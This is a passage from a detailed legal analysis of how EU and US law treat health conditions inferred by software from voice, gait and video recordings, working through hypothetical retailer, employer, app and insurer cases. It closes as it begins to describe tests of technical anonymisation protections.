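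Kröger and colleagues argue that such low awareness casts doubt on informed consent, and they favour legal limits that do not depend on consent. Their survey supports the first claim, since people who have never thought about voice inference cannot have weighed it when they accepted a company's terms. It is less clear that better information would fail to make consent more informed. A video of less than two minutes reduced interest in voice assistants, but the researchers did not test how well viewers had understood it.

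## How European law treats inferred health data

The main legal limit on health inference in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It forbids organisations from processing health data unless a listed exception applies, and it protects people even if they know little about the technology. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds rules for particular uses of software.

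Suppose a French retailer records its support calls after the usual notice about quality and training. A year later, without telling the callers, its marketing team buys software that scores every caller in the archive for depression, and uses the scores to decide whom to call with offers.

### The recording, the voiceprint and the score

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so a call recording stored under a customer's account number is personal data. The retailer needs one of the six grounds in Article 6 to keep it, such as the caller's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the caller's own interests do not override. Settling complaints is a plausible legitimate interest.

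Article 9 sets stricter rules for special category data, which includes data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and some biometric data. The GDPR defines biometric data as measurements of the body or behaviour that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person, and Article 9 protects them only when the purpose is to identify someone, so not every use of a voice recording qualifies. A voiceprint used to verify a customer meets both conditions. The depression software is not used to identify callers, because the retailer already knows who they are from the account number. The retailer could score every caller for depression and still truthfully write in its privacy policy that it does not use biometric identification.

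The score falls under a different definition, that of data concerning health. *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), a commentary by the Austrian privacy group noyb, gives the current wording, which covers personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. The GDPR's explanatory recital 35 extends this to past and future health and mentions disability and disease risk. An entry reading "moderate depression" in a customer's file easily meets this definition. The German labour court that ruled on the detectives' surveillance also treated notes on a man's gait as partly health data.

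| What the retailer does | Kind of data | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Records calls to settle complaints | Ordinary personal data, on the usual view | A ground in Article 6 |
| Compares a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint | Biometric data used to identify someone | A ground in Article 6 and an exception in Article 9 |
| Scores a caller for depression | Data concerning health | A ground in Article 6 and an exception in Article 9 |
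| Publishes the share of all callers with high scores | Not personal data, if the figure singles nobody out | Nothing for the figure, but scoring the callers already required an exception |

### Finding an exception

Article 9 lists ten exceptions, and none covers a company's legitimate interests. The health care exception requires a professional bound by secrecy, so a marketing team cannot rely on it. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public". It does not apply to a phone call, and it is a poor fit even for a televised interview. The celebrities in the Parkinson's studies spoke publicly years before their diagnoses, so they could not have chosen to make public an illness they did not know about.

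The remaining option is explicit consent. Under the *Lindenapotheke* ruling by the EU's highest court (CJEU, 2024), this requires giving the customer an accurate, full and easily understood account of the purposes and characteristics of the processing. A customer who accepts a notice about quality and training, which does not mention depression, has not given explicit consent to a depression score.

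The retailer also has a problem with purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not reuse data in ways incompatible with the purpose it collected them for. The German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen similarly argues that when someone rings a company about their health insurance, the company should not analyse their voice for conditions they have not disclosed.

Article 22 adds protection when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision may not be based on special category data without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. An unwanted sales call is probably not significant enough, but an automatic refusal to let a customer pay in instalments might be. A company that sells scores could also be responsible, because in *SCHUFA* (2023) the CJEU treated a credit agency's score as itself a decision where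 lenders relied heavily on it.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. It may therefore not cover someone who runs a downloaded model on a partner's home videos and keeps the result to themselves.

### Health facts that nobody stated

The retailer might reply that no caller ever told it anything about their health. Two rulings make that a weak defence.

The first, from 2022, is the CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*. Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A declaration could name the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner, and readers could often deduce sexual orientation from the two partners' names. The court held that Article 9 covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, reasoning that the special protection would otherwise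 lose much of its effect.

*Lindenapotheke* applied the same reasoning to health. A German pharmacist used Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. Customers entered their names, delivery addresses and details of the products. A competitor sued, arguing that these were health data and that the pharmacist had not obtained explicit consent. The German court was unsure whether they were health data, because a customer might be buying for someone else.

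The CJEU ruled that the medicine orders were health data because someone could deduce information about a person's health from them, even if the medicine was only probably for the customer. The protection can also extend to other people, for instance when a customer has the medicine delivered to a relative's home. By the same logic, a call in which someone describes a spouse's symptoms could contain health data about the spouse.

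The ruling also allows national laws that let competitors sue over GDPR breaches. This could matter when scoring is secret, because the retailer's customers do not know about the scores, but a rival that has turned down the same software might suspect that the retailer is using it.

### Does it matter what the company intended?

According to the CJEU, Article 9 applies whether or not a company is trying to obtain sensitive information, and whatever purpose it states. For example, a retailer might score customers' speech using slow tempo and flat pitch, which can point to depression. Calling the score "customer engagement" would not avoid Article 9 if the score still revealed depression.

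Taken literally, though, the ruling treats data as health data whenever someone could deduce a health condition from them. A recorded call would then be health data from the moment of recording, because software that can make such deductions exists. The odd result is that every call centre in Europe, and every shop with a security camera, would need explicit consent or another Article 9 exception just to record.

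The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took a narrower view in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. Footage of someone using a wheelchair is not automatically special category data, but it is if an organisation processes it to deduce such data. datenschutz-notizen similarly suggests that a voice may count as health information when a company uses technology that can draw conclusions about health from it.

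The guidelines predate both rulings, so they cannot settle the question, and neither ruling concerned voice, gait or video. Anyone can look up what an allergy tablet treats, but detecting depression from a recording requires a trained model, and even then the result is unreliable. A court would probably not treat all recordings as health data, if only because the practical consequences would be so large. That uncertainty doesn't help the retailer, however, because it has already analysed the calls.

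The uncertainty matters more to a company that stores recordings without analysing them or uses them to train a general audio model. The company can rely on a legitimate interest if the recordings are ordinary data, but it needs an Article 9 exception if they are health data, whether or not it wanted the health information.

### Does a wrong guess count?

The CJEU also made clear that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct. If software as accurate as the Ellipsis models screened callers like the telehealth customers who rang about a bill, about 73 of every 100 people it flagged as depressed would not have depression. Article 9 would protect them as much as the people flagged correctly. It would also protect callers with low scores, since "not depressed" is a statement about someone's health too.

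A company could argue that *Lindenapotheke* does not apply to its voice model. In that case, the medicine was clearly linked to an illness, and the doubt was about who would take it. With a voice model, the link between the voice and an illness may be false, and a program that guesses at random reveals nothing about anyone. The court's wording leaves little room for this argument, and a company that made it would have to admit that the scores it had paid for and acted on were worthless.

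The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but this right is hard to use against an inferred health score. A caller who disputes a depression score may have to disclose their actual medical history, and the retailer they called could reply that the score accurately records what the software produced. Some scholars have proposed a right to reasonable inferences to address this.

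### What the AI Act bans and what it regulates

The AI Act's definition of biometric data omits the GDPR's condition that the data must allow someone to identify the person. The Act's rules can therefore cover software that analyses a known caller's voice. Companies have some room to argue that they don't, because under a recital courts should interpret the term in the light of the GDPR.

| Rule | What it covers | Effect on the retailer | Applies from |
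|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on biometric categorisation | Inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | None, because health and disability are not on the list | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | Inferring emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | Protects its staff but not its customers | 2 February 2025 |
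| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm | Applies only if its offers do this | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform | Telling people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Makes secret scoring of voices unlawful if the software falls in either group | 2 August 2026 |
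| High-risk duties | Emotion recognition, and biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected traits | Requires risk management, human oversight and records | 2 December 2027 |

The first ban omits health, with the strange result that software that infers from a voice that someone is gay is illegal, but software that infers Parkinson's disease is at most high-risk. A ban on inferring health would have needed an exception for doctors, but that cannot fully explain the omission, because the emotion-recognition ban already has a medical exception.

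The high-risk category does include health, because it covers the traits Article 9 of the GDPR protects. Its duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start in December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including recruitment and life and health insurance pricing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. High-risk status does not make a use lawful, so the retailer would still need explicit consent under the GDPR.

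Under European Commission guidelines from February 2025, the emotion-recognition ban prohibits a call centre from using software to track anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers' voices. If the retailer's recordings hold the employee and customer on one channel, as Highmark's did, the software must separate their voices reliably or the retailer may end up analysing its own staff.

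The Act lists sadness but not depression among its examples of emotions, and it excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The Commission's guidelines limit the medical exception to certified medical devices, and say that a system for detecting depression or burnout at work would not qualify and would remain banned. This suggests that the Commission regards depression detection as emotion recognition, though courts do not have to agree. The ban would not cover a program that looked for Parkinson's in employees' voices, because it would not infer any emotion.

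The Act's biometric rules have another gap, because a transcript is not biometric data. A retailer could avoid all of these rules by transcribing its calls and having a language model score only the words, although Article 9 of the GDPR would still apply to the scores.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities explicitly mentions disability, but it concerns what a company does with the knowledge, so secretly inferring depression would not breach it on its own. The retailer might breach it by offering expensive credit late at night to callers with high scores, if the offers changed their behaviour and caused significant harm. The Act ties disability to long-term impairments, so someone with years of severe depression would have a better claim to protection than someone having a bad month.

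### The proposal to protect only what data "directly reveal"

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part amending the AI Act quickly became law. Parliament had voted 569 to 45 for its version of that part, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The part amending the GDPR is still a proposal.

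An early draft of that second part, leaked before publication, would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" someone's health status or other sensitive facts. According to the draft, data carry no significant risk when someone can infer a condition from them only by comparison or deduction, and the GDPR's general rules are enough. This limit would have been simpler for companies, which, as noyb concedes, often find it hard to separate sensitive data from the rest.

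The proposed wording would have undone both court rulings. noyb points out that the draft reused the court's phrase about deduction in *OT* but reversed its effect. Visits to a health clinic would no longer have been sensitive data, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. noyb gives the example of an employer who deduces illness from statistics on an employee's bathroom breaks.

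It is less clear how the draft would have treated a depression score. The retailer could have argued that an estimate does not directly reveal a caller's health, and the caller could have replied that "moderate depression" in a customer file does. The recordings themselves would almost certainly have lost protection as health data.

noyb also objects that a person who announces a cancer diagnosis would have kept the special protection, while a person who hides one would have lost it. This seems to be the best argument against the draft. Someone with early Parkinson's who has told only a partner needs protection against inference more than against disclosure, because there is no disclosure to misuse. noyb adds that the current word "revealing" comes from Convention 108, a data protection treaty that all EU countries have signed, so narrowing it could put them in breach.

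The Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved", according to Newman's *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025). The change does not appear in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) either, a compromise text that member states' governments discussed in May.

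The governments agreed their position in October 2026, but Parliament had not yet settled its own, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. A narrower definition could therefore return, though both the Commission and the governments have now left it out.

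### Other changes still under negotiation

One proposed exception to Article 9 would let AI developers process sensitive data that end up in their systems unintentionally. The May text limits this to "incidental and residual" processing and requires developers to erase such data where they reasonably can. It excludes sensitive data that users enter in prompts and data that are necessary for the purpose of the processing, so the retailer could not rely on the exception to score callers for depression.

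However, a company training a general audio model on millions of support calls might qualify for the exception. Its aim would then help determine whether it could use the data, even though the CJEU considers aim irrelevant to whether data are sensitive. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that this exception and a separate one for biometric identity checks would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data, particularly in large and opaque systems. The objection has some force here, because a model trained on voices for another purpose may still learn to represent signs of illness.

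The governments also want to make it easier to justify using personal data for AI as a legitimate interest. A legitimate interest satisfies Article 6, but anyone producing health scores would still need an exception under Article 9. noyb's *AI* (2026) therefore overstates the effect on health inference when it describes the agreed text as allowing companies to do almost anything with personal data "in the context of AI". Recordings that count as ordinary data until someone analyses them would be less protected.

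The Commission had also proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that cannot identify the person. A vendor that received calls without names or account numbers could then have claimed that the GDPR did not cover its scoring, even if the retailer later matched the scores to customers. White reports that the governments rejected the proposal and kept the existing definition.

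A proposed change to the rules on access requests could make secret scoring harder to discover. People can now ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber drivers have used this right to defend themselves at work. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might use this ground to refuse a worker who requests a depression score as evidence of discrimination. The EU's data protection authorities asked for a test based on abusive intention instead, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The governments' May text adopts that test and requires the organisation to prove the abuse.

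### Discrimination law and the UN disability convention

Discrimination law restricts acting on a depression score, in addition to the limits that data protection law places on producing one. A 2000 EU directive forbids employers from discriminating on grounds of disability, which the CJEU interprets as a long-term impairment that hinders someone's working life. The directive does not cover how shops treat customers, so the retailer's customers would have to rely on national law.

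A wrong inference is also harder to challenge under this directive than under the GDPR. In *Coleman* (2008), the CJEU protected a mother who faced discrimination because of her son's disability, so the victim does not have to be disabled. That reasoning might extend to an applicant whom an employer rejects because software wrongly labelled them depressed, but the court did not decide this.

Article 22 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to protect the privacy of disabled people's personal, health and rehabilitation information "on an equal basis with others". The EU and all its member states have joined the convention. The CJEU uses it to interpret EU law but has held that the convention lacks direct effect, so the retailer's customers could not sue on Article 22 alone.

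Article 22 also protects people from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy regardless of where they live or their "living arrangements". This is relevant to care homes, where the operator may install a radar sensor to detect falls and residents may have no practical way to refuse. If the operator also used the sensor's breathing data to look for Parkinson's, a court could cite that protection as a reason to interpret the GDPR's consent rules strictly.

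## How United States law treats inferred health data

The United States regulates personal data through separate federal and state laws rather than a general data protection law like the GDPR. Which laws cover a recording depends mostly on who holds it and why.

Suppose someone in Seattle films a two-minute video of themselves walking across a room, sitting down and talking about their week. Software analyses their walk and voice and flags possible early Parkinson's disease. The legal position depends heavily on whether a hospital, a phone app, an employer or an insurer has the video.

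### The hospital

The federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), applies to health plans, most health care providers and the contractors that handle data for them. Its privacy rule protects identifiable information that relates to someone's past, present or future health. If a video in a patient's file is flagged for signs of Parkinson's disease, the rule protects both the video and the flag, even if the flag is wrong.

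HIPAA restricts disclosure more than inference. The hospital would need the patient's written authorisation to sell the flag or send it to an employer. It needs no authorisation to use patient information for treatment, payment or "health care operations", which include quality improvement and case management. A clinic that filmed the patient's walk after knee surgery could therefore run the Parkinson's software on the same video without breaching HIPAA. The "health care operations" category may also explain how Highmark, a health plan, could have its members' calls scored for depression with only a general notice about recording.

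A hospital can also release data after removing 18 kinds of identifier, including voiceprints and full-face images, as long as it does not know that the remaining data could identify the patient. HIPAA then no longer applies to the data, which may still reveal Parkinson's. It is unclear whether a stick figure made from the walking video would pass this test. The list does not name gait, but it includes "biometric identifiers", and the Israeli study found a stable personal signature in joint positions.

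Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. They can complain to the federal health department, which enforces the law along with state attorneys general.

### The app

If the patient downloads the video and uploads it to an exercise app, HIPAA normally stops applying, because the app's developer is working for the user, not the hospital. Washington State's legislature cited this gap when it passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023, which covers companies of any size that do business in the state or target its residents.

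Under the Act, "collecting" health data includes inferring it, so the app collects health data when it produces the Parkinson's flag. It needs the user's consent first, unless the user has asked for a service that requires the data. An app that offers Parkinson's screening can screen people who request it, but an exercise app cannot add screening without its users' consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, so neither Highmark's notice about "quality and training" nor Ring's clause about product development would be enough.

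A company needs separate consent to share the flag, and it can sell the flag only with a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. Users can also ask for a copy of their health data and a list of every outside company that received it. An honest answer could reveal secret scoring.

The Act probably covers false inferences about a person's health as well as correct ones. Its definition of health data includes information that a company derives from non-health data, by algorithms or other means, and processes "to associate or identify" someone with a condition. A false Parkinson's flag still associates the user with the disease. A company might argue that a wrong guess identifies nothing, but that argument addresses only the main part of the definition, which covers information that "identifies" a person's health status.

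The Act also treats biometric data as health data, whether or not anyone draws a medical conclusion from them. It lists gait patterns "that contain identifying information" and voice recordings from which software can extract an identifier. The law firm BCLP, in *Washington My Health My Data Act FAQs*, calls this definition "quite a bit broader" than those in other laws. Washington's earlier biometric law, *RCW 19.375.010*, lists voiceprints but excludes audio and video recordings and any data generated from them, so a voiceprint made from a saved recording may fall outside it.

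The 2023 Act exempts publicly available information, but biometric data that a business collects without consent never count as public, so posting the video online would not remove all protection. The larger gaps are that the Act does not protect people acting in an employment context, bind government agencies, or cover data that federal credit-reporting law or state insurance privacy rules already govern.

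The state attorney general can enforce Washington's My Health My Data Act, and individuals can sue through the state's consumer protection law, but that law requires an injury to "business or property", which excludes distress. Someone who lost a job offer because an app shared an inference about their health might qualify. An early lawsuit under the Act, *Maxwell v. Amazon.com*, filed in February 2025, concerned location data from phone apps. No court appears to have applied the Act to a health inference from voice or gait.

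### Illinois and the meaning of "voiceprint"

Illinois gives individuals a stronger right to sue but covers less. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires companies to get a written release before collecting a biometric identifier. *740 ILCS 14/10* defines an identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry, which leaves out gait. The act also covers biometric information, defined as information based on one of these identifiers and "used to identify an individual".

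A flag for possible Parkinson's disease does not identify anyone, so Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) probably does not cover it. A company might still violate BIPA through how it produces the flag. Some systems detect depression from the embeddings that speaker-recognition software uses, and a court could well regard such an embedding as a voiceprint. It would be much harder to argue that a program measuring only pauses and speaking rate collects a voiceprint. A company might therefore need the speaker's written release to produce a depression score with the first method but not to produce the same score with the second.

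Courts have not settled how much analysis turns a recording into a voiceprint. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer alleged that drive-through ordering software analysed vocal qualities such as pitch and volume to infer traits such as age and accent. A federal judge let the claim proceed, at a stage when the customer did not yet have to prove it. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that face measurements are not biometric identifiers if they cannot identify anyone. That reasoning would help a company whose health software keeps only a few averages.

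BIPA also excludes information "captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), a case nurses brought over fingerprint scanners on medicine cabinets, Illinois's highest court held that the second category can include information from staff as well as patients. In *Vo v. VSP* (2020), a federal judge applied the health care exclusion to software that scanned shoppers' faces to let them try on glasses online.

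BIPA's patient exclusion could leave some app users in Illinois with little protection. A company that presents its voice app as a health service can argue more strongly that its users are patients and that BIPA therefore doesn't cover them, but presenting the app that way does not make it subject to HIPAA.

Where BIPA applies, individuals can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without showing any other harm. Since August 2024, a person can recover only once if a company scans them repeatedly in the same way. Employers can obtain consent more easily under BIPA than companies can in Washington, because BIPA lets employers require a release as a condition of employment.

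### California, Texas and Colorado

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, predispositions or abilities. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose such inferences to consumers who ask for their data, even if it generated them internally.

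California law mostly gives customers a right to find out about such inferences and object to them. A business generally doesn't need consent before inferring that a customer has Parkinson's. The customer can tell the business to limit its use of sensitive information, including health information, but this right applies only to sensitive information that the business handles in order to infer characteristics. By contrast, the European Court of Justice has held that Article 9 of the GDPR applies regardless of purpose.

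Unlike Washington's health-data law, California's law protects employees and job applicants. Since January 2026, its regulations have required a risk assessment when a business systematically observes employees or applicants and uses software to infer their health.

Texas's biometric law covers almost the same list of identifiers as Illinois's and also omits gait. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. An amendment that took effect in January 2026 exempts the use of biometric identifiers to develop AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a particular person. A developer could therefore train a Parkinson's detector on Texans' voiceprints without the consent the law otherwise requires.

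Colorado regulates biometric identifiers and health inferences separately. Since July 2025, its biometric rules have covered data that someone could process to identify a person, so a gait measurement may qualify even if nobody uses it that way. These rules also protect employees. The rules on health inferences classify an inference that indicates a mental or physical health condition as a "sensitive data inference", which usually requires consent. The Parkinson's flag closely fits this definition, but the provision does not protect people acting as employees or job applicants.

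| Law | Data covered | Does it cover a health guess? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Identifiable health information held by providers, health plans and their contractors | Yes, but they can often make one without asking | Federal health department and state attorneys general |
| Washington's 2023 health-data law | Consumer health data, including some gait and voice data | Yes, explicitly | Attorney general, and individuals who lose money or property |
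| Illinois's BIPA | Voiceprints, fingerprints, eye scans, and hand and face geometry | Probably not, though it may cover a voiceprint used to make one | Individuals |
| California's privacy law | Personal information held by larger businesses and by firms that trade heavily in data | Yes, if it forms part of a profile | Attorney general and privacy agency; individuals only after some data breaches |
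| Texas's biometric law | Much the same list as Illinois | Probably not | Attorney general |
| Colorado's privacy law | Personal data, with extra rules for biometric identifiers | Yes, explicitly | Attorney general and district attorneys |

The number of general state privacy laws rose from 20 to 24 in 2026, according to *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (Salow, 2026). Connecticut also amended its law to let people have profiles and inferences deleted, according to slides from the law firm FKKS (2026).

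### The employer

If the person in Seattle recorded the video as part of a job application, the main protection is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), which applies to employers with at least 15 staff. Before offering someone a job, an employer may not conduct a medical examination or ask whether the applicant has a disability, but it may ask whether they can do the work, such as lifting boxes.

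The employer in this example asked nothing about health, but running the software may still count as a medical examination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA at work, defines a medical examination as a procedure or test that seeks information about someone's impairments or health. It considers several factors, including whether the test is designed to reveal an impairment, whether a health professional interprets it and whether it normally takes place in a medical setting. The Parkinson's software clearly meets the first factor. It may not meet the others, but under the EEOC's guidance one factor can be enough.

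The closest precedent is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). When deciding on promotions, the company used a personality test that psychologists also use to help diagnose mental illness. Rent-A-Center argued that it had scored the answers only for traits relevant to the job. The appeals court ruled that the test was still a medical examination, because its designers had intended it at least partly to reveal mental illness. By that reasoning, an employer could not avoid the ADA by taking a model built to detect depression and calling its output an "energy score".

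No court appears to have decided whether health scoring of an interview recording is a medical examination. An employer might argue that it isn't, because its applicants only gave an interview, while Rent-A-Center's staff had to take a special test. An interviewer who notices a tremor hasn't conducted an examination, and software that analyses the recording arguably just observes more carefully. This argument seems weak for a program built to find a disease, since the employer has to choose the program and run it for that purpose. It is stronger for a general communication score that happens to be low for someone with dysarthria.

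Even if the communication score isn't a medical examination, the ADA bars tests that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That rule fits the complaint about Intuit and HireVue better than the rule on medical examinations, because the alleged problem was poor transcription of a deaf accent.

The ADA restricts medical examinations less after a job offer than before one. After making an offer, an employer may require an examination if everyone entering the same kind of job must take one, but it may reject someone because of the results only for job-related reasons. Once the person starts work, any examination the employer requires must be job-related and consistent with business necessity, so a call centre could not screen all its staff for depression without such a justification.

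US law gives people more protection against wrong guesses about their health than the EU's employment directive does. The ADA protects people whom an employer *regards* as having an impairment, whether or not they have it. An applicant rejected because software wrongly indicated Parkinson's could bring a claim. The exception for impairments that are both minor and expected to last six months or less would not cover Parkinson's.

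Applicants may have difficulty finding out that an employer is analysing a recording of them, because the ADA does not require the employer to tell them. Illinois has required notice and consent for AI analysis of video interviews since 2020, but most states have no such rule. Federal enforcement has also weakened. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its guidance on AI and disability from its website. Later that year it moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others but there is no proof of intent. Neither step changed the ADA, and applicants can still sue.

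A different federal law, which Congress passed in 1988 mainly to restrict lie detectors, forbids most private employers from using a "voice stress analyzer" to judge whether a job applicant is honest. An employer who used software to detect lying in an interview would break this specific ban, but a challenge to software that detects depression would have to rely on the ADA's general wording.

### A contrast with genetic information

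The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars employers, with a few exceptions, from requesting, requiring or purchasing genetic information about applicants or staff. An employer breaks the rule by obtaining the information, even if it never uses it, and the same rule applies before and after a job offer. The ADA's ban on examinations and inquiries does not mention buying information, so an employer that bought a health score from a data broker could argue that it had not examined anyone.

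Huntington's disease shows how narrow GINA is. A DNA test can reveal the gene for it decades before any symptoms, and GINA bars employers from seeking that result. Software that detected early Huntington's from irregular stride times would reveal the same inherited disease, but GINA would not apply because the software does not analyse genetic material, so only the ADA would offer protection.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) could apply if a recording showed a job applicant's relative, because the law's definition of genetic information includes illness in family members. If an employer analysed a family's home video and concluded from the father's gait that he had Huntington's disease, it would have acquired genetic information about the applicant. This follows from the wording of the law, though no reported case seems to have tested it.

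### The insurer

Insurers may use a Parkinson's flag to set prices for some products but not for others.

| Type of insurance | May an insurer use a health inference to price or refuse a policy? | Does GINA bar the use of genetic information? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual and small-employer health insurance | No, if the plan follows the Affordable Care Act | Yes |
| Large-employer health insurance | Not to charge one member more, though the whole group's price can reflect its health costs | Yes |
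| Medigap, which supplements Medicare | Often, outside periods when insurers must accept everyone | Yes |
| Life, disability and long-term care insurance | Generally yes, subject to state law | No |

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets insurers vary an individual's health insurance premium only by age, location, tobacco use and family size. A health insurer that scored callers' voices for signs of illness could not lawfully use the scores to raise their premiums, but it could use them to choose whom to call about a care programme. Short-term health plans are exempt from these rules and can usually reject people because of their health.

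Life insurers have always asked about illness, so state laws mostly regulate how they use the answers. Insurers must generally be able to justify price differences by differences in expected cost. That standard applies to groups, so a health inference can meet it even if it is wrong about most of the people it flags. An insurer that charged wrongly flagged customers more might well be acting lawfully. The ADA offers those customers little help because it largely leaves insurers' risk assessment to state law.

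Since 2021, Colorado has barred insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate on grounds that include disability. If an insurer buys a health flag from another company, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act may also apply, because it covers reports on personal characteristics that companies sell for insurance or employment decisions. If it does, the insurer would have to tell a rejected customer about the report, and the customer could dispute it. An insurer that analyses its own recorded calls would avoid this duty, because the Act doesn't treat information from a company's own dealings with a customer as such a report.

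### The Federal Trade Commission's biometric statement

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, even when no privacy law covers the data. In May 2023 it explained how it would apply this power to voices, faces and movement in its *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information*. The statement covers recordings of a person's voice and gait, and software that claims to determine personal characteristics as well as software that identifies people.

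Some of its examples fit health inference well. A company should not mention some purposes for collecting biometric information while hiding other important ones. Telling callers that it records them "for quality and training purposes" before scoring them for depression could be such a half-truth. Companies also need evidence for their accuracy claims, which can be deceptive if they hold only for certain groups or rest on tests that do not match real conditions. A company would therefore be taking a risk if it advertised the near-perfect dysarthria scores from laboratory recordings as its accuracy on phone calls.

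A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC's example is a shop that secretly collects biometric information as people walk through it. Using a technology with known high error rates can also create unjustifiable risk when a more accurate, less risky alternative exists.

The *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* was never binding, and the FTC must still prove a breach of an existing law in any case it brings. In January 2026 the FTC's website still listed the statement, with no notice of withdrawal. Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, the commissioners who issued it, have all left the FTC, and the agency's priorities have changed.

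The biggest change was the August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, in which the FTC announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law, or discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. The policy does not name the biometric statement, but it undercuts the part where the FTC warned of discriminatory results and noted that voice and face analysis may be especially error-prone for disabled people. The FTC could still pursue a vendor for lying about its product's accuracy for disabled speakers, but it would not pursue one because an honestly described product worked worse for them.

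In September 2026 the FTC withdrew a 2021 statement on data breaches by health apps, saying in its *Rescission of Policy Statement* that a 2024 rule had replaced it. That rule still requires many health apps to notify users when they share health data without permission, according to CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers*. The rule would be little help against a retailer or insurer that keeps a secret file on someone, because it covers only health records that people manage or that companies keep mainly for them.

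The FTC's penalties are limited too. According to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), the Supreme Court has ruled that the agency cannot obtain refunds through the court route it had often used in Section 5 cases. The FTC has sometimes made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data instead, as it did with Ring. Deletion could cost a company more than a fine if its main asset is a voice model.

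### Attempts to override state law

State laws provide most of the explicit protection for inferred health data, so a federal law that pre-empts (displaces) them could remove much of it. The proposed SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill, would replace many state laws with a single national standard. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, has compared the bill with state laws. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

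The White House has also tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order, which directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026 (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the argument about truthful outputs does not fit Washington's health-data law well, because that law requires a company to get permission before inferring Parkinson's but does not require it to change the result.

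States may also narrow their own laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Just Math*, published in September 2026, reports that legislatures across the country are considering a new exemption from the definition of biometric data. Such an exemption would matter most in Illinois and Texas, where a health score gets little protection unless a company creates a voiceprint or face scan to produce it. In Washington and Colorado, separate provisions on inferred health data would still cover the Parkinson's flag.

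## Tests of technical protections

A law can forbid a company to score its callers for depression. Technical protections try to make such scoring impossible, either by altering the recording or by keeping it away from anyone who might analyse it. However, most software that alters recordings is designed to hide who is speaking or walking. It changes as little else as possible so that doctors and researchers can still use the recording, and it may therefore leave signs of an illness intact.

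### Two tests and a prepared attacker

Suppose software turns a recording into a protected version. In a linking test, an attacker receives the protected version and some recordings of a named person, and must decide whether they are all of the same person. In a health test, the attacker receives the protected version and must decide whether the person recorded has a given condition.

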